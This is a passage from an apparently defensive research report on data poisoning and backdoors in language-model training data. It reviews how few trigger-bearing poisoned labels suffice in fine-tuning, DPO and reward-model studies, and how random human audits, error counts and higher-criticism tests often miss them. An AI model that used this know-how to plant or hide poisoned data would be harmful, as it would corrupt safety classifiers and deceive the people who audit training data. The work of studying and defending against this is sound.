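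In the easiest case for the attacker, no clean example uses the trigger's direction at all. Suppose b identical poisoned examples contain only a trigger of strength r. Training then chooses the trigger's weight, a, separately from all the other weights, by minimising

½a² + C × b × max(0, 1 − ar).

The solution is a = Cbr until ar reaches 1, when the model has fully learned the poisoned examples. This happens once b is at least 1/(Cr²). Neither formula includes the size of the dataset. A stronger trigger reduces the number of poisoned examples needed, and with a strong enough trigger, one is enough.

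When clean examples overlap with the trigger, they dilute the effect of the single poisoned example, so the strength that Peinemann and colleagues require of it grows roughly in proportion to n. An attacker may be able to make numbers in a table that extreme, but nobody can make a phrase in a text message a thousand times stronger. The proof also does not cover whether a defender could spot such an outlier.

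The calculation also assumes that training adds up the errors. If training instead averaged them over the whole dataset and kept the penalty on large weights fixed, each poisoned example would count for less as n grew, and the fraction of poisoned examples would matter. Fine-tuning a language model is probably closer to adding, because it updates the model on every small batch, and a larger dataset means more batches. This would also fit the finding that an attack needs fewer poisoned examples when the learning rate is higher.

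### When the fraction matters

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the clearest opposing evidence in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed one model to admire a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or visibly favoured it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to name the target as their favourite, and none of the 11 data filters the researchers tried reliably prevented this.

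To see what the effect depended on, the team trained Gemma 3 on mixtures of clean and poisoned answers. At a fixed poisoned fraction of 40%, 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 had as strong an effect as 4,000 out of 10,000.

This is expected if clean data contradicts the poison. Each poisoned answer can carry only a faint slant, and every clean answer shows the model how to respond without it. In the terms above, m grows with the dataset. But the comparison covers only a doubling in size, at a poisoned fraction about 400 times that of the running example. The choice of questions also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended questions, the model named the target more than half the time, compared with under 20% for moderately open-ended ones. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, which worked with 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000, but this doesn't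 show that it needed that many.

Some changes of attitude need far fewer than a thousand examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them answers hostile to Joe Biden. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed close to the maximum bias the test could measure. The clean examples were passages from books, which presumably rarely mentioned Biden, so his name worked much like a trigger, although nobody had intended it to be secret.

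The same study also tested a true backdoor, meant to make the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. Most of the GPT models did not learn it, again with 100 or fewer poisoned examples. This time the clean examples were similar programming tasks with a different year and secure code. The amount of clean data that resembles the poison seems to predict these results better than whether the attack has a trigger.

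The number of poisoned labels an attack needs may also depend on model size. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from less exposure, though the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. If the general pattern holds, a count measured on an 8-billion-parameter model could overstate the number needed against a much larger one.

### Preference labels

Early experiments on preference data needed many more poisoned labels. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used 42,537 comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained a reward model on the data and used that model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning.

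Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmless answer higher fell from about 75% to 44%. That is slightly worse than guessing, so its judgement had become more unreliable than reversed. With 5% poisoned, the share fell to 28%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed about the same throughout.

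The chatbot was harder to corrupt. About 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, had to be poisoned before it gave harmful answers in response to the trigger, though 3% was enough if the attack was limited to one topic or if reinforcement learning ran for two passes. Two passes at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr suggest that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned comparisons from the effect of their fraction, because the second pass repeated the same prompts and the size of the dataset never changed.

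Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, poisoned the same dataset but trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO). They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, compared with the 3–4% they attribute to the earlier work on reinforcement learning. These figures make DPO look more vulnerable than it is, because the 0.5% applies only when the attacker picks the most influential comparisons. When the comparisons were picked at random, DPO needed 4–5%.

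With Llama 2 7B, poisoning a chosen 0.5% of the labels worked about as well as poisoning 4% at random. After five passes, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.26 with 0.5% poisoned at random, 3.42 with 0.5% chosen, and 3.43 with 4% at random. To choose the labels, the attacker needs the dataset and a model trained on a clean copy of it, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential examples for one model were mostly not the most influential for another. An insider could get the dataset and a suitable model much more easily than someone posting text on the web.

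Theoretical work also separates these two kinds of attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset. It also cites an earlier proof that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need many of them. A small, carefully selected set of flips can be enough to mislead training, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

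With DPO, even a large fraction of poisoned labels does not guarantee that an attack succeeds. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons to train models to criticise AI whenever the subject came up. After training, two models assigned the poisoned answer a higher probability than its alternative in 98.7% and 99.6% of cases, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. Yet the attack had limited success when the models wrote their own answers. One possible reason is that DPO rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the two answers. A model can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely, without becoming likely to write the poisoned one.

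The victim model also makes a large difference. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the comparisons in one dataset so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen name after a trigger. For the name "Trump", this raised the share of answers mentioning it by 96 percentage points in Llama 2 7B but by less than 2 points in Yi 1.5 9B. The effect generally grew with the proportion of poisoned comparisons, but the number of poisoned comparisons would have grown too, since Fu and colleagues poisoned a share of existing datasets.

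### Wrong labels and altered text

Many of these attacks changed the text as well as the labels, and some changed only the text.

| Experiment | What the attacker changed | Poisoned examples | Size of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Text | 250 | 6–260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Question and answer | 50–90 | 1,000–100,000 |
| Bowers and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Query and class label | 32 | 8,000–33,000 |
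| Pallakonda and colleagues | Date and agent's commands | 750–1,000 | Up to about 6,400 |
| Bowen and colleagues, political bias | Text | Up to 100 | 5,000 |
| Draganov and colleagues, mixtures | Answers | 2,000–4,000 | 5,000–10,000 |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Prompt and preference label | 212 | 42,537 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with trigger | Prompt and preference label | 212 chosen, or 1,700–2,100 random | 42,537 |
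| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | Preference label only | 10,600 chosen, or 21,300 random | 42,537 |

The attack in the last row is the only one that relies on wrong labels alone. Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped preferred and rejected answers but left the prompts unchanged, aiming to make the model more harmful in general. Flipping a deliberately selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Because no trigger set the poisoned comparisons apart, every clean comparison about harmful requests counteracted them.

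The low counts for class and preference labels all come from attacks that also put a trigger in the text. In the running example, someone who can edit only the label column could not copy the attack by Bowers and colleagues unless the queries already contained the trigger. Jha and colleagues avoided this requirement with images, but mostly by changing 1,000 labels. None of the experiments in the table planted a backdoor in a language model by changing a few dozen labels and nothing else.

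## What a random human audit can find

The simplest way to look for bad labels is a random audit, in which people check u labels drawn uniformly at random from the n in the dataset. An attack with a trigger needs roughly the same number of poisoned labels however large the dataset is, so a random audit has difficulty finding them when the dataset is large.

### The chance of meeting a poisoned label

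Suppose for now that a reviewer recognises every poisoned label they read. The audit then fails only if the sample contains none of the b poisoned labels. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y items from x. There are C(n, u) possible samples, and C(n − b, u) of them contain no poisoned label, so the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − C(n − b, u) / C(n, u).

This is the textbook formula for drawing black and white balls from an urn without putting them back. The numbers in it are enormous, but there is an easier way to reach the same answer. Imagine that the auditor has already chosen the u labels, and that the poisoned labels then fall at random among the n positions. The first one falls outside the sample with probability 1 − u/n. The second has one position fewer to fall into, so its probability is 1 − u/(n − 1), and so on for all b of them. Multiplying these terms gives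 the exact chance of missing every poisoned label. No term is larger than 1 − u/n, so the chance of meeting at least one is never less than

1 − (1 − u/n)^b.

*On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* (Aslam, Popa and Rivest, 2007) derives its formulas for checking elections by swapping the roles of the audited items and the bad ones in this way. The approximation errs on the safe side because it slightly understates the auditor's chance of finding a bad item.

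In the running example, a 1% audit, of 330 labels, misses all 32 poisoned labels with probability 0.99^32, or about 72%. A 5% audit, of 1,650 labels, misses them all about 19% of the time, and a 10% audit about 3% of the time.

The same pattern holds for other kinds of data. According to the calculation in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a 10% sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of including a single bad one. The approximation is inaccurate when bad items make up a large share of a small collection. If half of 100 items are bad and the auditor reads one, the true chance of finding a bad item is 50%, while the approximation gives 39.5%. Poisoned labels are much too rare for this error to matter.

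The attacker must not be able to predict the sample. An insider who knew which 330 labels the reviewers would read could poison others instead, so the team should draw the sample after the labels are final and hide the selection from anyone who can edit them.

Second, the team must draw individual labels, not whole batches. Suppose that the 33,000 labels come in 33 batches of 1,000, and that all the poison is in one batch because it came from one source. Reading three whole batches would find the poison 9% of the time, whereas reading 3,000 labels drawn one by one would find some of it 95% of the time. Vets have the same problem with herds, because animals that live together tend to share diseases. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the usual correction for surveys that estimate how common a disease is, which is to multiply the sample size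 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of animals tested per herd and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are.

### How many labels to review

The most useful formulas for planning such an audit come from work on election fraud. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) assumes an adversary who tampers with only as many voting precincts as it takes to change the result, because each extra one raises the risk of discovery. Someone who poisons labels has the same reason to poison no more than necessary.

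Rivest starts from a rule of thumb called the Rule of Three: to have a 95% chance of meeting a bad item, take a sample large enough to contain three bad items on average. To see why, suppose the auditor puts each item back after reading it, so that every draw has the same chance b/n of being bad. The chance that t draws are all good is (1 − b/n)^t, which is close to exp(−tb/n). This falls to 5% when tb/n equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, or almost exactly 3. Therefore

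t = 3n/b.

For the running example, this gives 3,094 labels. It is slightly too many, because an auditor who puts items back will sometimes draw the same one twice. Rivest corrected for this by counting only the distinct items that such a sample would contain on average, which gives

u = n(1 − exp(−3/b)).

The answer is now 2,953 labels. Rivest had no proof that the correction was right, but compared it with the exact answer for every n up to 5,000. It was never more than four too large, and it was too small only in a few cases with a single bad item. Aslam and colleagues later proved that the estimate is always large enough. Their own tighter formula, for a chance c of meeting a bad item, is

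u = (n − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b)).

With c = 95%, this gives 2,948 labels. The difference of five labels doesn't matter in practice. The team must review about 8.9% of the data, or 2,950 labels, for a 95% chance, and about 13.4%, or 4,400 labels, for a 99% chance.

The next table shows how much a random audit's chance of finding a poisoned label depends on the number of poisoned labels. The experiments described earlier needed about 32 for a safety classifier, 250 for a backdoor planted in pretraining, and up to 1,000 for an agent that leaks credentials.

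| Poisoned labels | Chance that a 1% audit misses them all | Chance that a 5% audit misses them all | Share to review for a 95% chance of meeting one | Labels to review out of 33,000 | Labels to review out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 19% | 8.9% | 2,950 | 89,400 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 970 | 29,500 |
| 250 | 8% | Under 0.01% | 1.2% | 390 | 11,900 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0.3% | 100 | 3,000 |

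A fixed percentage is a poor basis for an audit. California required officials to audit 1% of precincts, but Rivest points out that a 1% sample is large enough only if there are at least 300 bad items. A labelling team that spot-checks 1% of its data likewise checks too little if fewer than 300 labels are poisoned.

The auditor also has to decide what value of b to plan for, which is harder with labels than with votes. An election auditor can calculate it from the margin of victory. If nobody would dare to change more than 20% of the votes in a precinct, reversing a one-point margin in a county with 400 equal precincts means tampering with at least ten of them. A labelling team has no such margin and must rely on experiments with other models and data. If an attack needed only 16 poisoned labels, the audit would have to cover 17% of the dataset instead of 8.9%.

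### Why a larger dataset needs a larger audit

The size of the audit depends on the size of the dataset. This may seem wrong, because pollsters can survey about a thousand people whether a country has five million inhabitants or 300 million. Rivest makes the same point with well-mixed sand. If a certain fraction of the grains are black, a handful is enough to find one, whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach.

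If the poisoned fraction f stays the same, a larger dataset doesn't need a larger audit under the Rule of Three. The rule sets the sample size at 3n/b for b poisoned labels among n, which equals 3/f. Election fraud roughly fits this case, because overturning a one-point margin takes more tampering in a larger electorate. In Rivest's example, the auditor needs to check 103 of 400 precincts when ten are corrupt. With 4,000 precincts and the same margin, the adversary must corrupt 100, and the auditor needs to check only about 117. The audit would never need more than 120, however many precincts there were.

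If the number of poisoned labels stays the same, the poisoned fraction shrinks as the dataset grows, so the auditor's work grows in proportion to the dataset even though the attacker does nothing more. With 32 poisoned labels among a million, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 89,000 random reviews, thirty times as many as in a dataset of 33,000. If 32 of the 1.19 million examples used to train Qwen3Guard were poisoned, it would take about 106,000.

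The comparison would be more favorable to the defender if the attack's success depended on the fraction of the data poisoned. If the attacker had to poison 1% of the data, 300 reviews would be enough for a dataset of any size.

### Reviewers who miss poisoned labels

So far the reviewer has been perfect. Let s be the reviewer's sensitivity, the chance that they flag a poisoned label when they read it. A poisoned label now escapes in two ways: it may be outside the sample, with probability 1 − u/n, or it may be in the sample and the reviewer may miss it, with probability (u/n)(1 − s). These add up to 1 − s·u/n, so the chance of catching at least one is about

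1 − (1 − s·u/n)^b.

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 50% finds as many poisoned labels, on average, by reading 1,000 labels as a perfect reviewer finds by reading 500. In the running example, a 5% audit by such a reviewer would miss the attack 44% of the time instead of 19%, and the reviewer would have to read about 5,900 labels instead of 2,950 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned label.

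Vets need this kind of calculation when they test part of a herd or shipment for disease, since their tests also miss some cases. Cameron and Baldock extended the urn formula to tests that can miss a diseased animal or give a positive result for a healthy one. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* uses their version to plan how to screen traded salamanders.

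Even when reviewers are unreliable, an audit is more likely to catch an attack if they each read different labels than if two people read each label. Suppose the team can do 3,300 readings and the sensitivity s is 50%. If each reading covers a new label, the audit misses the attack 19% of the time. If two people read each of 1,650 labels and either can flag it, the sensitivity rises to 75%, but the audit covers half as many labels and misses the attack 29% of the time.

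All of this assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of noticing each poisoned label, which may be too optimistic. The 32 labels share a trigger, and a reviewer fooled by one may be fooled by all. A trigger phrase like the one Bowers and colleagues used, which gives a reason to let the message through, might well persuade a tired person too. If reviewers recognise every poisoned label in half of all attacks and none in the other half, their average sensitivity is 50%, but even reading the entire dataset would expose only half of the attacks.

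### How sensitive real reviewers are

No study in this area has measured how often people notice poisoned labels in safety data. The closest evidence comes from experiments on people who check machine-suggested labels.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested value described as correct "according to the AI", and had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors modelled on real LLM mistakes. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

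Workers caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors with values taken from the wrong table cell. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the labelling rules. In the running example, a 95% chance of success requires about 3,600 reviews at a sensitivity of 82%, and about 9,500, or 29% of the dataset, at 31%.

Which figure is more relevant depends on the poison. Anyone can see that a plain request for bomb-making instructions is harmful. But judging a technical question like those in the data of Bowers and colleagues takes the codebook and some knowledge of biology. A reviewer who doesn't know the biology could easily do as badly as the workers did on the rules.

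Some of the results also suggest how to run an audit. Workers reported fewer errors when they had to correct each one, so Beck and colleagues recommend having a different group make the corrections. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested labels that actually came from an LLM. Their 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of tags, as a list described as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted. Five people labelled each excerpt,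 and a label counted if at least three chose it.

The annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they worked without help, and between 81% and 87% when they could see the suggestions. Grading GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions also made it appear much more accurate, raising its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.47 to 0.79.

This is only indirect evidence about sensitivity, because the task is subjective and GPT-4 may have been right where the annotators disagreed with it. Unaided annotators rejected 60% of the suggestions. If people who saw the suggestions would have accepted the other 40% anyway, they objected to only 22% to 32% of the ones that an unaided group would have rejected. That is roughly comparable to the 31% that Beck and colleagues found for errors that depend on the rules.

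The remedy is to have the reviewer label each item without seeing the machine's label, then have a program compare the two. This need not take longer. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. At 54 seconds per label, one person would need about 45 hours for 2,950 labels and about 1,350 hours for 89,400.

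### When errors are rare

Both experiments probably overstate how well reviewers would do in an audit, because the reviewers had plenty to object to. More than half of the scored suggestions in the emissions study were wrong, compared with about one in twenty labels in the running example. People tend to overlook things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a well-known experiment in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing the target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

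Adding more reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students did no better, because a majority vote improves on a single person only if each person is right more than half the time. A team that wants to catch rare errors should therefore follow up a label if any reviewer flags it, though this will produce more false alarms.

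Audit reviewers may not be affected this strongly. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent studies in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Audit reviewers rarely get such feedback. But the students who sorted blood cells got none in the main part of the experiment either. The researchers had told them how many cells were cancerous, so telling reviewers that wrong labels are rare may be enough to make them miss more. All of these studies used images, and the effect could be different for text.

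A team can measure its reviewers' sensitivity by planting labels it knows are wrong. If the reviewers catch 60 out of 100, their sensitivity is about 60%, with a standard error of five percentage points. The more closely the planted errors resemble real poison, the better the estimate. The team needs to remove the planted errors before training.

Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. Epping and colleagues tried something similar on a platform where workers label medical images. One image in five was cancerous, but the researchers varied the share of cancerous images in the practice set, on which workers received feedback. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when that share was half than when it was a fifth. Other attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets, have been less successful, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*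 (2026) describes the effect as stubborn.

### Meeting one poisoned label is not finding the attack

A reviewer who finds a poisoned label during an audit may not recognize it as part of an attack. The reviewer sees one harmful query labeled "harmless", corrects the label and moves on. In the running example, an audit of 2,950 labels contains about three poisoned labels on average, among roughly 150 ordinary errors.

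A reviewer probably has to see at least two poisoned labels, and realise that they share the same odd phrase, to notice that something is wrong. The audit of 2,950 labels has only a 79% chance of including two or more, and a 1% audit has a 4% chance. The team must review about 14% of the dataset, or 4,600 labels, for a 95% chance of seeing at least two, and about 18%, or 6,100 labels, for the same chance of seeing at least three.

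Financial auditors do the same calculation when they decide in advance to tolerate one error in the sample. *Planning*, a textbook chapter on audit sampling, gives an example with 1,000 items, of which 30 are wrong. The auditor needs a sample of 94 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30, and 147 for the same chance of finding at least two.

Even these figures hold only if one person sees all the errors. If ten reviewers share the work and each corrects what they find, the two or three poisoned labels will probably go to different people. The team should collect every flagged item in one place and look for features the items share.

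Removing the attack by random audit alone is close to impossible. For a 95% chance that the sample includes all 32 poisoned labels, the reviewers would have to read all but about 50 of the 33,000. Even if they read every label with a sensitivity of 99%, they would miss at least one of the 32 more than a quarter of the time. Removing only some of the poisoned labels may be enough, since a backdoor becomes less reliable with fewer examples. But an audit of 2,950 labels would remove only about three and leave 29, which is probably enough for the attack to work much of the time. The audit is mainly useful for revealing that there is an attack, because once someone has recognised the trigger, a text search can find the rest.

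### What a clean audit shows

If the reviewers find nothing wrong in u labels, the team can be 95% confident, by the Rule of Three, that the rate of bad labels is below about 3/u. For a clean 1% audit of the running example, this upper limit is 0.9%, or about 300 labels. The audit would rule out a crude attack that poisoned 3% of the data, but not one that poisoned 32 labels. After 2,950 clean labels, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or 32 labels.

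Aslam and colleagues describe the audit as a test of the hypothesis that at least b items are bad. If a large enough sample contains no bad items, that is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. A bad item in the sample is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis, because fewer than b bad items could easily produce the same result.

The 95% is the probability that an audit of this size would find at least one poisoned label if the dataset contained b of them. It is not the probability that the dataset is free of poison, which also depends on how likely poisoning was before the audit. Suppose a team thought there was a 10% chance that someone had planted 32 poisoned labels. If perfect reviewers audited 1% of the labels and found no poison, that chance would fall only to about 7.5%. After a clean audit of 2,950 labels, it would fall to about 0.6%.

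Hardly any audit of machine-written labels will find no errors. If 5% of labels have ordinary errors, a 1% audit will find about 17 wrong labels. The team can then say with 95% confidence that the overall error rate is below roughly 8%, which is too high a limit to rule out a poison fraction of 0.1%. The stricter limit still applies to any specific kind of error that reviewers looked for and did not find, such as obviously dangerous requests labelled "harmless". The team should divide that limit by the fraction of such errors that reviewers catch. If they catch only half, there could still be up to about 600 such labels after a 1% audit that finds none, instead of 300.

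## How ordinary label errors hide deliberate ones

An audit will find ordinary errors whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. When these errors outnumber the poisoned labels by about fifty to one, as in the running example, a team will have trouble detecting the poisoning by checking for more errors than usual or by looking for a few labels that seem more suspicious than the rest.

### How often LLM annotators and people disagree

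LLMs and people agree most often when there is a definite right answer. In *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini judged whether another model had solved mathematics problems correctly. Master's students then judged 1,000 solutions from each of three datasets using a reference answer, and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9%, 93.4% and 94.8% of them.

Agreement is lower for hate speech and safety. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that an LLM judge gave the same label as people to 86.4% of about 7,800 texts, and to 87.6% of a newer set of 900. In the newer set, the rate of disagreement varied with the model that wrote the text, and was 36% for OPT, an early open model, and 17% for GPT-4. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people checked each label in a sample of LLM-produced labels. Their individual answers matched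 the LLM's label 88.1% of the time for the original queries, but only 72.6% of the time for chatbots' responses.

People also disagree with each other. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6 separately labelled the mistakes that AI agents had made. The two people agreed with each other on 86.8% of decisions, and GPT-5.6 agreed with them on 88.0% on average. No annotator could have averaged more than 93.4% agreement with the two people, because nobody can match both when they disagree.

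### When a disagreement is not an error

When a language model and a human annotator disagree on a label, the human is sometimes wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 texts that o3-mini or GPT-4o had apparently labelled incorrectly. The human annotators were wrong in 28.6% of o3-mini's cases and 41.9% of GPT-4o's. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two LLMs agreed with each other but not with the human label on about 9% of items, and both models' accuracy rose after people rejudged disputed items.

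The most extreme figures come from physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine 152 cases that three benchmarks had marked as wrong. Only four were real mistakes by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, faulty reference answers or errors by automatic graders, one of which rejected a correct formula because it was written differently from the reference. The team had selected questions that GPT-5.6 failed on every attempt, and a strong model is most likely to fail consistently when the answer key is wrong, so the share of false alarms among ordinary disagreements is probably much lower.

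Disagreement can also be a good sign of error. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper judge, on questions with objectively correct answers. People who reviewed 69 disputed items without knowing which judge had given which verdict sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one.

If the person's label was the wrong one in a third of disagreements, an LLM that disagreed with people on 5% to 14% of labels would be wrong on roughly 3% to 9%. The 5% in the running example is therefore plausible, though these figures leave out cases where both gave the same wrong label. Some tasks are much harder. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla, and GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of only 0.42 on comments about politicians.

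### Counting the errors

Suppose that a team could check all 33,000 labels against the truth, and knew that exactly 5% are usually wrong. It would expect 1,650 errors, but the number varies by chance from one clean dataset to the next. If errors are independent, its standard deviation is

√(n × e × (1 − e)) = √(33,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 40,

where e is the ordinary error rate. Thirty-two extra errors are only 0.8 of a standard deviation. If the team accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would raise the alarm at about 1,715 errors, and it would catch the attack only about one time in five.

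The same reasoning gives the number of labels, u, that the team would have to check for a reliable answer. Poison at a fraction f adds about uf errors to the sample, while the standard deviation of the count is √(u × e × (1 − e)). To limit false alarms, the alarm must sit z₁ standard deviations above the usual count. To limit missed attacks, the poisoned count must on average lie another z₂ standard deviations above the alarm. The extra errors must therefore cover both distances:

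uf = (z₁ + z₂) × √(u × e × (1 − e)).

Solving for u gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)² × e(1 − e) / f².

For a 5% risk of each mistake, z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645. With e = 5% and f = 0.1%, the team would need to check about 510,000 labels, more than fifteen times the number in the dataset.

Because the poison fraction is squared in the denominator, halving it quadruples the number of labels that must be checked to detect poisoning from an error count. Finding a single poisoned label in a random audit would take only twice as many checks. Even checking the whole dataset would reliably reveal poisoning from the error count only if at least about 130 of 33,000 labels were poisoned, or about 720 of a million. For the 32 poisoned labels in the running example to be detectable this way, the ordinary error rate would have to fall below about 0.3%.

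Real teams don't know the usual error rate exactly. An estimate from 1,000 clean labels has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, or about 230 labels in the full dataset, which is seven times the size of the attack. The rate also changes with the model, the prompt and the material. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million labels from 18 LLMs on 37 social science tasks, varying the models and prompts within reasonable limits. When they used the labels to test hypotheses, labelling errors led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of them, even with the best models. A new prompt or a new source of texts could easily move the error rate by more than the 0.1 points that the attack adds.

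Counting works better for a narrow and rare kind of error. If an LLM labels a plainly dangerous request "harmless" only once in a thousand items, the team would expect 33 such errors, with a standard deviation of about six, and 32 more would be hard to miss. The team would still have to check every label, or some smaller group certain to include the poison. It must also have chosen the right kind of error to count.

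### Counting the labels in each class

A simpler test is to compare class sizes, which doesn't require checking any labels. If the attacker always assigns the same false label, that class should be slightly larger than normal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered this test in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, after planting backdoors in a face recognition system with as few as five poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000. They rejected the test because the clean data already had far more images of some people than of others.

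The running example has the same problem. If half of all incoming queries are harmful, the number of harmful ones in a dataset of 33,000 has a standard deviation of about 91. Relabelling 32 of them as harmless changes the count by about a third of a standard deviation, and a change in the source of the queries would probably change it much more. Class proportions could reveal an attack only if the false label was normally very rare. For example, 32 extra labels would stand out in a category that usually received ten.

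### Giving each label a suspicion score

Counting treats all errors alike. A detector might instead score each label by how suspicious it looks, and the team could then check whether there are more high scores than expected. Statisticians have studied this problem in detail. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) give the example of a secret signal that slightly raises the power at a few unknown radio frequencies.

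In their model, clean items have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small fraction of items have scores from the same curve shifted upwards by μ. Donoho and Jin write the fraction as n^(−β), where β is the sparsity exponent, and the shift as

μ = √(2r log n),

where log is the natural logarithm and r measures the strength of the signal. The highest of n clean scores is usually close to √(2 log n), or about 4.6 for 33,000 labels. If r is 1, a typical poisoned label therefore looks about as suspicious as the most suspicious clean one.

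The question is how large r must be before anyone can tell a dataset with some shifted scores from one with none. Yuri Ingster, a Russian statistician, found the answer in the 1990s. The detection boundary is

r = β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾,

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1.

Above the boundary, the best test makes almost no mistakes once n is large enough. Below it, no test does better than guessing.

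For 32 poisoned labels among 33,000, β = 1 − log 32 / log 33,000, or about 0.67. The boundary is at r = 0.17, a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations.

The best test normally requires β and r, which a defender doesn't know in advance. Donoho and Jin showed that a method called higher criticism reaches the same boundary without them. The name and the basic idea come from John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of his 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

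Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels of significance and takes the largest discrepancy. The first step is to turn each score into a p-value, the chance that a clean label would score at least as high. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, the statistic is

HC = the maximum over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

Here i/n is the fraction of labels at least as suspicious as the i-th, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the fraction expected in clean data. Each term is an error count like the one above, with a different definition of "suspicious". Usually i runs up to half of n. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) recommend leaving out p-values below 1/n, which make the statistic unstable. In their simulations with 25,000 clean scores, this version exceeded 3.26 only 5% of the time.

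### Knowing that poison exists and knowing where it is

A team that learns its dataset is poisoned still has to find the poisoned labels, which takes a much better detector. According to *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014), the boundary for picking out most of the shifted items with few mistakes is r = β. The necessary shift is

√(2β log n) = √(2 log(n/b)),

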